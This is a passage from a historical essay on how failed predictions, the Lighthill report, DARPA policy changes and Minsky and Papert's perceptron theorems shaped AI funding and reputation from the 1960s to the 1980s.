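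Pierce wanted the government to keep funding research on computers and language. In a statement attached to the report, he recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, more than the average of $2 million a year that machine translation and related work had received. He wanted large projects because experiments with "miniature models of language" had misled people before. Harvey Brooks, chairman of another Academy committee, passed the statement on because people feared that the report, read alone, might end support for linguistics as well.

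The fear was reasonable, since most of the funded research on processing language was on full-scale machine translation (Hutchins 1996). Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a small number of American institutions still had translation projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. The Air Force went on using machine translation and in 1970 installed a new system, Systran, developed by a former member of the Georgetown project. A leading AI textbook, quoted by Muehlhauser, therefore exaggerates when it states that the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

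Failed promises were a large part of the reason. Dostert had promised machine translation within three to five years. Twelve years later, ALPAC saw no prospect of the working product the sponsors had wanted. But the committee wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need for machine translation. Thousands of translators were underemployed, so machine translation would have had to be both good and very cheap to compete. The failed promises were also those of people like Dostert, not Simon's or Minsky's forecasts of thinking machines.

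### Why Britain asked for a report

In September 1971 Brian Flowers asked James Lighthill to assess AI. Flowers was the chairman of the Science Research Council, which paid for most university science in Britain. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician, famous for his work on fluid flow, who had never worked in AI. *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*, the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of his papers, quotes the request, which covered the subject's "achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs".

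The Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh wanted an American PDP-10. The Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) mentions that the Council was concerned about costs. The Council was also getting conflicting advice. In 1972, a panel of computer specialists recommended that it give machine intelligence special encouragement.

Lighthill spent about two months reading and writing to people. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a study based on Lighthill's and Michie's papers, cites an estimate of £491.40 for Lighthill's expenses, based on 39 days at £12.60 a day. Lighthill finished his survey in 1972, and the Council published it early in 1973 with replies from four British scientists. The published version left out all his comments on particular British research.

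### Lighthill's argument

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divides AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people in particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical.
- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system:** programs that model how brains work or how people see, remember and use language.
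- **B, the "bridge" between them:** "building robots", by which Lighthill meant any machine or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job, including chess programs and SHRDLU.

He thought A and C had achieved respectable things, though far less than people had hoped. B was the part that made AI a single subject, and he thought it had failed.

Lighthill began by arguing that the successful programs worked because their programmers had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about a narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. He concluded that the intelligence in these programs was mostly human. A chess program judged positions with a formula that people had based on their own experience of the game, and the computer added only speed and reliability. Even so, the best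 chess programs played at the level of an English county club.

A general-purpose program could not rely on knowledge of one subject, so it had to search through possibilities, and these multiplied too quickly for it to succeed, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill considered the failure to recognise this problem the main general cause of the field's disappointments. Over the next 25 years, he expected category B to decline and categories A and C to separate, with A moving towards engineering and C towards psychology and biology.

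He also suggested that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth, since the robots played games, did puzzles and stacked bricks like small children. He admitted that this was highly uncertain.

Lighthill referred repeatedly to the field's predictions. He wrote that most AI researchers admitted they were disappointed, and that the "lamentable failure" of publicised forecasts had embarrassed them further. Some of the forecasts were recent. Scientists he considered able and respected had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He did not name these scientists.

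Some of his own forecasts were better than theirs. He reported a general view that nobody would build a system able to learn and organise a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, and nobody did. But he also called recognising handwriting "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s US Postal Service machines were reading handwritten addresses.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, argued that B should stand for basic research. It had its own aim, to find general principles of intelligent behaviour, and the other two categories depended on it for ideas and trained people. Michie made the same point with an analogy. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, and nobody would call "building wind tunnels" the link between aircraft design and the study of birds. He also complained that Lighthill had put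 computer chess in B but a robot that packed parcels in A. This objection is serious because Lighthill could always assign work that proved useful to A or C, leaving B with the failures. He did something similar with SHRDLU, which he praised warmly before crediting its main contribution to the psychology of language.

But Michie's colleagues did not all defend him. Sutherland thought much British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and that Edinburgh's postgraduate course had missed the essence of the subject. He wanted Britain to buy a PDP-10 and send promising students to MIT, but advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, agreed with Lighthill about robots and valued AI mainly for what psychologists could learn from it about the mind. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist,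 basically accepted Lighthill's conclusions. He called artificial intelligence a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities, but thought it would be disastrous to stop supporting all of them.

In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, where Lighthill argued against Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Michie showed a film of Freddy, Edinburgh's robot, which could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and assemble them. Its builders needed an hour or two to show it the parts of a different toy and a day or two to program the assembly. Freddy was far from a general-purpose robot, but its work was similar to the factory automation that Lighthill wanted Britain to support.

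McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, published in the field's main journal in 1974, rejects Lighthill's three categories because they leave out AI's main scientific work. He described this work as studying how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. Playing chess, for example, requires looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". He also corrected Lighthill about chess programs. Experiments had shown that they usually went wrong because they had failed to examine a line of play, not because they had misjudged the final position, so the choice of what to search mattered more than the formula for evaluating positions.

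McCarthy was also unimpressed by the complaint that people had to supply the knowledge. Nobody knew a good general way to put knowledge of the world into a program, and finding one was much of what AI researchers were trying to do. He added that they had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. This is true, but it does not answer Lighthill's stronger point that heuristics had worked only in narrow subjects.

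In the last part of his review, headed "Did We Deserve It?", McCarthy complained that much of AI had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works or what anyone can learn from it. He also conceded that the inventors of general schemes, including GPS, had published predictions that depended on their schemes being right, and "regrettably they were mistaken". He asked them to be more guarded in future. He judged AI only moderately successful, progressing faster than most social sciences but slower than many physical ones. He mentioned that he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs did not get much better by 1978. He lost it that year, when the chess master David Levy beat the best of them.

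### Michie and Edinburgh

In 1974 the University of Edinburgh broke up Michie's department. He kept a small research unit, and most of his colleagues formed a new department of artificial intelligence. Work on Freddy stopped. A history published with the Lighthill papers by the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory's computing archive describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among British academics and at the Council.

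Some AI research in Britain continued. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support in all but two universities, but the country had only two main groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex. Edinburgh researchers got the use of a PDP-10, and by 1977 David Warren and his colleagues had written a fast compiler on it for Prolog, a logic-based programming language used by AI researchers worldwide. In 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a significant increase in Edinburgh's staff and facilities, and the government soon funded AI again as part of a national computing programme named after its chairman, John Alvey.

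Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, maintains that the Council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar, whose work Haigh cites, is more cautious in his summary. He found that the Council gave the apparently independent report "a preliminary steer".

Other departments at Edinburgh, which had heavy teaching loads, resented the laboratory's publicity and its concentration on research. Lighthill discussed his task with Alan Cook, a physicist who was about to leave Edinburgh for Cambridge, and Agar suspects that Cook was especially frank. In 1982 Lighthill wrote to the Council's chairman that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" and that the main work had gone on very satisfactorily "while Michie moved to the sidelines". He blamed difficulties there for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. The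 letter shows that Lighthill was pleased with the result ten years later, but it is weaker evidence of what Flowers intended in 1971.

Agar has another explanation for Lighthill's conclusions. Throughout his career, Lighthill had believed that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. He had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, where mathematicians worked alongside people who designed aeroplanes. Industry provided a check on category A, and experiments on brains and behaviour provided one on category C, but category B had no outside check. Someone with this belief would probably have judged B harshly even if nobody in AI had made a prediction.

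Failed predictions explain less of the funding cuts in Britain than of those in machine translation. They gave Lighthill some of his best material and made it harder for Michie to dismiss Lighthill's criticisms. But the Council was also being asked for a lot of money by researchers who disagreed with one another, and the laboratory that wanted most of it had many enemies. British AI would probably have suffered less if Michie had been easier to get on with, even though Simon's predictions for 1967 had failed.

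### Congress and DARPA

The most important change in the United States came before the Lighthill report, which some accounts say spread doubt there. In late 1969 Congress passed an amendment by Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, that barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Many histories of AI, including Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, date the restriction to 1973, but Congress had already softened it by then. After a year, a potential relationship to a military function was enough, though defence officials remained much more careful about what they supported.

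The amendment's supporters worried during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over university research, and they wanted civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation to pay for basic science. The amendment was not about AI, but the AI laboratories had more to lose than most because ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and had attached few conditions to the money.

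In 1975 George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who had helped invent the liquid-crystal display, became DARPA's director. He expected anyone who wanted money to explain, without jargon, what they were trying to do, how people did it at the time, what was new about their approach, and who would care if it worked. They also had to say how long it would take, what it would cost, and how DARPA would know that they had succeeded. DARPA still uses versions of these questions.

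The AI laboratories were not used to them. Licklider, who had returned to run the computing office in 1974, still believed in finding good people and leaving them alone, and he had to defend this approach to the director, Heilmeier, who disagreed. Heilmeier wanted the laboratories to show that AI could do useful tasks that didn't require a machine to think like a person, such as reading Morse code through noise, picking key words out of speech, or helping the Navy interpret sonar signals.

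Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, describes Heilmeier as brilliant and controversial, but says he worked effectively with the field's leaders and mediated between them and the Pentagon. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, judged that Mansfield's amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but that the promise of important applications kept up overall funding.

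Broken promises made the laboratories' position worse. Moravec later told the historian Daniel Crevier that many researchers had promised DARPA far too much, delivered less, and then promised even more in the next proposal because they felt they couldn't promise less than before. Still, Heilmeier put the same questions to people in every field DARPA supported, and Congress had objected to undirected military research whether or not it succeeded.

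### The speech-understanding programme

ARPA had already tried a more disciplined approach with speech. In 1969, three years after the ALPAC report, Pierce published a letter comparing the attraction of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. ARPA went ahead anyway. A study group under Allen Newell specified what a system should be able to do after five years, and from 1971 the agency spent about $3 million a year, or $15 million in all, on rival projects at Carnegie Mellon, Bolt Beranek and Newman, the System Development Corporation and elsewhere.

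The group wanted a machine that could respond correctly to connected speech about a single narrow task, and it set numerical targets for success. The best result came from Harpy, a system that Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon for asking questions about a collection of documents.

| | Target for 1976 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, with slight adjustment for each | Five, each of whom first read about 20 sentences |
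| Grammar | Highly artificial | Artificial, with about 33 possible next words on average |
| Sentences misunderstood | Fewer than 10% | 5% |
| Speed | A few times as long as the speech, on a 100 MIPS computer | 80 times as long as the speech, on a 0.35 MIPS computer |

Harpy took 80 seconds to process each second of speech on a 0.35 MIPS computer, which is 28 million instructions. The 100 MIPS computer specified in the target, which nobody at Carnegie Mellon had, would have needed only 0.28 seconds.

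Harpy did much of its computation before anyone spoke. A program combined the grammar, the possible pronunciations of each word and the ways neighbouring words blur together into a network of about 15,000 points, in which every path was a sentence the system allowed. As someone spoke, Harpy followed many paths at once and dropped those that matched the sounds much worse than the best one. This heuristic kept the search small, but a cough could make Harpy drop the right path too early.

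Harpy had therefore met the numerical goals, and Dennis Klatt of MIT, who reviewed the programme in 1977, agreed. The other systems did worse. Bolt Beranek and Newman's understood 44% of its test sentences, and the System Development Corporation's understood 24%. But those percentages are not comparable, because the Bolt Beranek and Newman grammar allowed about 196 possible next words, six times as many as Harpy's. Newell's group had specified the size of the vocabulary but not the difficulty of the grammar, and Harpy's builders benefited from that.

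Harpy could recognise only the sentences in its network, so users had to learn which ways of asking a question were allowed. This also made its success unconvincing to DARPA. According to Crevier, people at the agency had hoped for a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands and felt that the researchers had misled them. DARPA turned down a proposed five-year continuation. The programme ran until 1976, as planned, contrary to an often-repeated online story that DARPA cancelled Carnegie Mellon's speech contract in disgust in 1974.

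A failed prediction does not explain this loss of funding well, because the researchers had made a careful prediction and arguably fulfilled it. DARPA wanted something useful, and meeting the target did not guarantee that. It began funding speech recognition again in the 1980s, and Harpy's method of keeping only the most promising paths, now called beam search, became standard in later systems.

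## Which parts of the field lost their standing?

DARPA's disappointment with the speech programme came in the middle of what people now often call the first AI winter, which Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates from 1974 to 1980. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, thinks the 1970s were hard for a few famous laboratories but a time of steady growth for everyone else. He disputes the usual account, in which the Lighthill report destroyed confidence in AI, sponsors in several countries followed Britain's example, and the whole field shrank.

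### Counting members and words

Haigh's best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. He reports in Communications of the ACM that SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. The ACM grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the share of ACM members who belonged to SIGART rose from at most one in forty to one in eleven.

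He also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which measures how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English texts. Use of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily until 1980. The related words "cybernetics" and "automata" became much rarer over the 1970s.

Universities were also teaching more AI. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh compares the ACM's model curricula for computer science degrees. The 1968 version recommended AI only for master's students and for undergraduates concentrating on theory. It called the course "essentially descriptive" and suggested that lecturers might simply survey successful programs. By 1978 the ACM was recommending an elective on the field's basic concepts and techniques, and seven textbooks had appeared since 1971. American researchers founded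 a national association for AI in 1979.

None of this measures funding. A programmer could join SIGART out of curiosity. The group's bulletin later described American AI research as a few highly visible sites with major efforts, many sites with fewer people, and scattered researchers in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Membership could have tripled among the last two groups while the first lost half its grants. Computing was also growing fast. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, a sixfold increase, while SIGART grew between five and six times from 1969 to 1978. AI may only have kept its share of young computer scientists.

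Word counts are a poor guide to reputation, because a mention of artificial intelligence counts the same whether the author admires it or calls it a fraud. The counts also stalled in the mid-1960s, even though the leading laboratories had plenty of money and confidence in those years.

But these counts do fall when a field collapses. After the boom of the 1980s ended, the use of "artificial intelligence" in print dropped to less than a third of its peak by 2010. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. Nobody has found a similar drop in the 1970s. This is good evidence that the number of people interested in AI did not shrink then, but it doesn't show how much money they had or what their colleagues thought of them.

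The Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, is better evidence of colleagues' opinions. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon all won it in its first ten years. After Newell and Simon's award in 1975, no AI researcher won until 1994, and Haigh counts nine winners from theoretical computer science in between. Prizes come years after the work they reward, so the gap reflects what the committees thought of the AI of the late 1960s and 1970s. AI attracted more people in that decade but lost its place at the top of the discipline.

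### What insiders remember

People who worked in the best-known laboratories remember the 1970s as much worse than the membership figures suggest. Alan Bundy arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971. In the abstract of his talk *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Bundy, 2019), he blames the report for a drastic reduction in funding "not just in the UK, but across the World". He is a good witness to events at Edinburgh, but a researcher there was in no position to see why DARPA, the American agency, changed its mind, which it did for its own reasons.

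Richard Gabriel (2024), in *AI*, a talk about his career, tells a similar story from MIT. After graduating from Northeastern University, he spent a year in an office at the MIT laboratory, thanks to its director, Patrick Winston. Then "the first AI Winter hit", and Winston suggested that he leave with David Waltz, who had just finished his doctorate and was going to teach at the University of Illinois. Gabriel believes that Lighthill's report influenced DARPA and then him.

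Gabriel's experience in Illinois supports both sides. He and Waltz went there to start a new AI laboratory, so the field was spreading even while its old centres were short of money. But an AI degree would have needed a bill in the state legislature, and the mathematics department was unsure about both AI and Waltz. It told Gabriel that he would have to pass all its ordinary doctoral examinations and write a dissertation that satisfied Minsky and Papert at MIT as well as Waltz. He moved to Stanford instead.

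Historians of the field, many of them AI researchers, disagree about when the bad years began or whether there were any. Muehlhauser compares several of their accounts. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook has a section on 1966 to 1973 called "A dose of reality". Daniel Crevier wrote that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". But Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". In Pamela McCorduck's history, Danny Hillis remembers the MIT laboratory growing explosively in 1974, the year the AI winter supposedly began.

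These accounts contradict one another less than they seem. Crevier was judging how far the field was from building an intelligent machine, while Nilsson was thinking of overall funding and excitement about applications. A sponsor who had given up on thinking machines could still pay for a program that interpreted sonar signals. Hillis's memory is harder to reconcile with Gabriel's, since both were at the same laboratory within a year or two of each other. Their circumstances may explain the difference, since Hillis was a first-year student impressed by demonstrations and Gabriel needed a job.

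Haigh thinks the winter story became popular because the researchers with the most to lose from DARPA's new rules were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. According to TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, a summary of a podcast interview he gave in January 2026, he also claims that the people who first described the late 1970s as a "global retrenchment", in the 1990s, were mainly MIT insiders. He is developing the argument in a book about AI as a brand, which was still forthcoming in December 2025, when New Books in Science released *Thomas Haigh on the History of "AI" as a Brand*.

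He is probably right that "winter" is too strong a word for the field as a whole, but insiders did not invent the hardship afterwards. In 1982, when money was plentiful again, Winston told *Fortune* about "the days when it was difficult to get funding for AI". He said this had made researchers exaggerate more and more, and he worried that the new enthusiasm would end in great disappointment, "as happened before".

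### From general reasoning to expert knowledge

Newell and Simon had hoped that a powerful method of reasoning, supplied with a modest number of facts, would solve problems of every kind. By the end of the 1970s, few researchers still believed this. In her popular 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich wrote that one of the few "hard and fast results" of the field's first twenty years was that intelligence requires knowledge.

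Researchers therefore turned to how to store knowledge. In 1974 Minsky proposed "frames", descriptions of typical objects and events arranged in a hierarchy. A frame for a bird might include the assumption that it flies, and a program would rely on this unless a more specific frame, such as one for penguins, cancelled it. Microworlds such as SHRDLU's also went out of favour as a route to general intelligence. Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, later said that he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue and that the program had never worked reliably even with its blocks. He left AI for software design.

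When a program needs a lot of knowledge, it helps to choose a narrow subject. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the former student of Simon's who led the work on DENDRAL, concentrated on the specialised judgment of scientists and doctors. His group's programs became known as expert systems. Diagnosing a blood infection takes years of training, but it seldom requires the everyday knowledge needed to understand "The box was in the pen", such as the size of a toy box.

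Mycin, the group's program for diagnosing blood infections, shows how an expert system worked. Gabriel gives one of its rules: if a laboratory stain shows that the organism is gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped and lives without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is a bacteroides. The strength is a "certainty factor", on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules supported the same conclusion, Mycin used the second to reduce the remaining doubt in proportion to its strength. Two rules of strength 0.6 thus gave 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.84.

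Somebody had to get the rules out of the experts. According to Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM, a "knowledge engineer" did this in several rounds:

1. The engineer interviewed an expert and wrote down candidate rules.
2. The program applied the rules to test cases.
3. When it made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it.
4. The expert explained what was wrong, and the engineer changed the rules.

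Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred good rules were enough to match a professional. His group also removed the medical rules from Mycin and offered the rest, called Emycin, as a shell that others could fill with rules about another subject. Like GPS, Emycin was a general reasoning program, but nobody expected the general part to supply the intelligence.

The best-known commercial system was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It turned a customer's requirements for a VAX computer into a configuration the factory could build. The first version had 480 rules. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

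This success largely supported Lighthill's point that AI programs worked when people put detailed knowledge of a narrow subject into them. Lighthill took this as a reason to doubt that AI was a single subject, but Feigenbaum saw it as a discovery about intelligence and a guide to further work.

The general ambition survived. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, began a project called Cyc to write down everyday knowledge on the scale of an encyclopedia. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program would know enough to learn the rest by reading. In the 1960s Bar-Hillel had dismissed this kind of encyclopedia as a fantasy. Cyc eventually grew to 30 million rules without becoming able to educate itself.

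### The 1984 warning

Investors and governments were much more interested in expert systems than in encyclopedias. Japan announced a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers in 1981, and Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response. In 1983, DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included self-driving military vehicles. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes. Muehlhauser concludes that this second wave of hype was mostly about useful programs for narrow tasks, with little talk of human-level AI.

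Older researchers were still nervous. Drew McDermott of Yale, who had already criticised his colleagues' habits in 1976, chaired a panel on these worries at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of the panel, begins with his worst case, which he did not think very likely. Within five years, DARPA's vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, every new company would go bankrupt, and funding for AI would dry up. Researchers would rush to rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with the nuclear winter feared after an atomic war.

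Roger Schank, also of Yale, admitted that one of his predictions had failed. Ten years earlier his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he thought he could do all the things he had promised in ten years. "It's been ten years," he said. "I haven't done them." He now thought fifty years might not be enough. He was less worried about journalists than about large companies, which were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read one book. He expected the companies' presidents to complain to the Secretary of Defense when those groups failed.

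He also complained that researchers' expectations had become too low, a point most histories leave out. He said they had stopped arguing about unsolved problems and started giving slick talks about products, and that new students might come to believe a doctorate meant "building another expert system".

John McDermott, the designer of XCON, doubted that disappointed sponsors walk away. He argued that a manager who wants a perfect program and gets a helpful one is still better off than before, and will probably become better informed rather than angry. This argument is reasonable as long as enough of the programs are helpful. When a member of the audience then asked for examples other than XCON, McDermott named several but said he didn't know how much money they saved or how regularly people used them.

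The warning was accurate. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and most of the market for expert systems collapsed soon afterwards. Companies that had bought the software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 Digital Equipment had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules in its expert systems.

The panel is also evidence in the argument about the 1970s. Wikipedia attributes the 1984 warning to Schank and Minsky, describing both as having lived through the earlier winter, but Minsky was not on the panel. None of the speakers mentioned an earlier winter in their opening remarks. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University used machine translation as his historical precedent for a collapse. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA, listing what might go wrong, described a moderate retrenchment as a return to the conditions of four or five years before, and treated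 McDermott's winter as something worse. He therefore saw 1979 and 1980 as lean years but not as a catastrophe.

### Changing the name

Researchers had started using other names well before McDermott's joke. In September 1982, British officials and academics planning their return to the field called it "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", according to the archive page *Lighthill 1973 Report*. In the United States, promoters often used "expert systems" as a less controversial label than "artificial intelligence". That name became an embarrassment too, and in the 1990s companies sold the same basic idea, programs that follow coded rules, as "business logic".

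People who worked on learning from data mostly called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge wrote that many of them would be surprised, and possibly irritated, to hear their work called AI, because they thought of AI as a long list of failed ideas. Haigh quotes this in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) and adds that the description was already out of date when Wooldridge's book appeared in 2021.

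Some researchers had reasons other than embarrassment for not calling their work AI. IBM's speech recognition group, which trained statistical models on enormous amounts of text from the 1970s on, never regarded its work as AI. The leaders of AI had defined the subject in a way that excluded neural network researchers. Embarrassment is a clearer explanation in Britain, where the same community used the name AI before Lighthill's report and avoided it afterwards.

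### The long silence about human-level AI

The early predictions did lasting damage, especially to the question of when machines would match people. Haigh observes that references to the Turing test and to machines with broadly human abilities vanished from the textbooks once the predictions had become embarrassing. The 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought* opened with Turing's paper on whether machines can think, but Winston's 1977 textbook opened with the aims of making computers "more useful" and understanding the principles behind intelligence. In 1983 Rich defined AI as getting computers to do things that people were, for the moment, better at, a definition she said avoided the philosophical arguments.

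Published forecasts nearly stopped as well. The collection Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to find when it would match an estimate of the brain's, so they didn't depend on any judgment about how AI research was going. After the 1972 survey that Michie reported, the next one Muehlhauser knew of that asked experts for a date was in 2005.

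The count of three is weaker evidence than it looks, because the collection is small and patchy and most early papers in the field didn't give dates either. But 33 years without a known survey is striking for a field growing so quickly, and people who were there noticed the change. Crevier wrote that older researchers had realised during the 1970s that their schedule was far too optimistic, and that some of them warned younger colleagues against overclaiming when funding returned in the 1980s. Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who took over the MIT laboratory in 1997, complained that nobody talked any more about reproducing "the full gamut of human intelligence" and that the field had retreated into specialised subproblems (Haigh quotes him with some sympathy).

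Human-level AI became a respectable subject again under a new name, artificial general intelligence. Haigh credits Shane Legg, a co-founder of the British company DeepMind, with popularising the term. By 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was predicting human-level AI within four or five years, a shorter time than Simon had allowed for a computer to become chess champion.

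## What did mathematicians prove about the limits of AI methods?

Between 1969 and 1974, mathematicians published several theorems about what certain machines and methods cannot do. These gave critics of AI more authority than the failed predictions did, because they were harder to answer. The failed predictions showed only that nobody had built an intelligent machine yet, and an optimist could reply that it would take a little longer. The earliest theorems came from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of AI, and concerned the work of a rival school.

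### A perceptron and exclusive-or

Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) is a mathematical study of the trainable networks that Frank Rosenblatt had promoted. The simplest perceptron has several inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and a threshold t, it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t.

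To train a perceptron, you show it examples and adjust the weights a little whenever it gives a wrong answer. Rosenblatt and others had proved that this procedure always finds weights that fit all the examples, if such weights exist.

For some simple tasks they don't exist. Exclusive-or is the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron that got all four cases right would have to meet four conditions:

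| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work, however long the training.

### Parity and connectedness

Researchers already knew about exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert's new results were about more powerful perceptrons, whose input is a picture made of black and white points. Each perceptron has many detectors, and each detector can compute anything about the points it receives, which are only some of those in the picture. The perceptron then multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Minsky and Papert asked how much of the picture the detectors need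 to receive.

To tell whether the number of black points in a picture is odd, a task called parity (or exclusive-or when there are only two points), the machine needs a single detector that looks at all the points. Suppose the machine always gets parity right, and the most points any one detector looks at is k out of n. Parity doesn't depend on where the black points are, so we can rearrange the points in every possible way and average the machine's totals, and the average will still be on the correct side of the threshold. This average depends only on the number of black points, m, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, below it again when m is 2, and so on up to n, so it crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n.

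Another task is to tell whether all the black points form a single connected figure, using detectors that each cover only a small region. A figure might consist of three long parallel lines, one above another, with a short stroke at each end that joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. All three lines are connected if one stroke goes up and the other goes down, but one line remains separate if both go the same way.

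With both strokes going up, the figure is disconnected, so the total must be no higher than the threshold. Moving only the left stroke down connects the figure, so it must raise the total above the threshold, and so must moving only the right stroke down. When the lines are long enough, no detector covers both ends, so moving both strokes down adds the two increases. The total is then even higher and the perceptron outputs "connected", but the bottom two lines are now joined at both ends and the top line is on its own. This is the exclusive-or problem again. With a harder argument, Minsky and Papert proved that detectors that each depend on some fixed number of points, however far apart, also fail once the picture is large enough.

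People are not very good at this task either. Only one of the two spiral patterns on the book's cover is a single piece, and most people have to trace the lines to find out which. An ordinary computer program can trace them easily.

### What the book left open

Adding a layer makes exclusive-or easy to compute. Unit A outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means at least one input is 1. Unit B outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means both inputs are 1. A third unit that outputs 1 when A − B > 0.5 then computes exclusive-or. This was already known in 1969, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of such units can compute any logical function.

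Networks with two layers were hard to train because Rosenblatt's procedure gave no way to tell whether a wrong answer came from A, B or the final unit. Minsky and Papert briefly discussed networks with more layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" this judgment.

It was also wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight in a multilayer network contributed to an error. It requires units whose output changes smoothly instead of jumping from 0 to 1, and it is not guaranteed to find the best weights. Researchers train today's language models with it.

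Many people nevertheless came to believe that Minsky and Papert had refuted neural networks in general. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed people on both sides in 1989 to find out why. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a later article, Olazaran traces the "official" reading, that neural networks had to be abandoned, to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own leaders and its own way of distributing money. Specialists had considerable room to interpret the results differently, and people rewrote the official history after neural networks revived.

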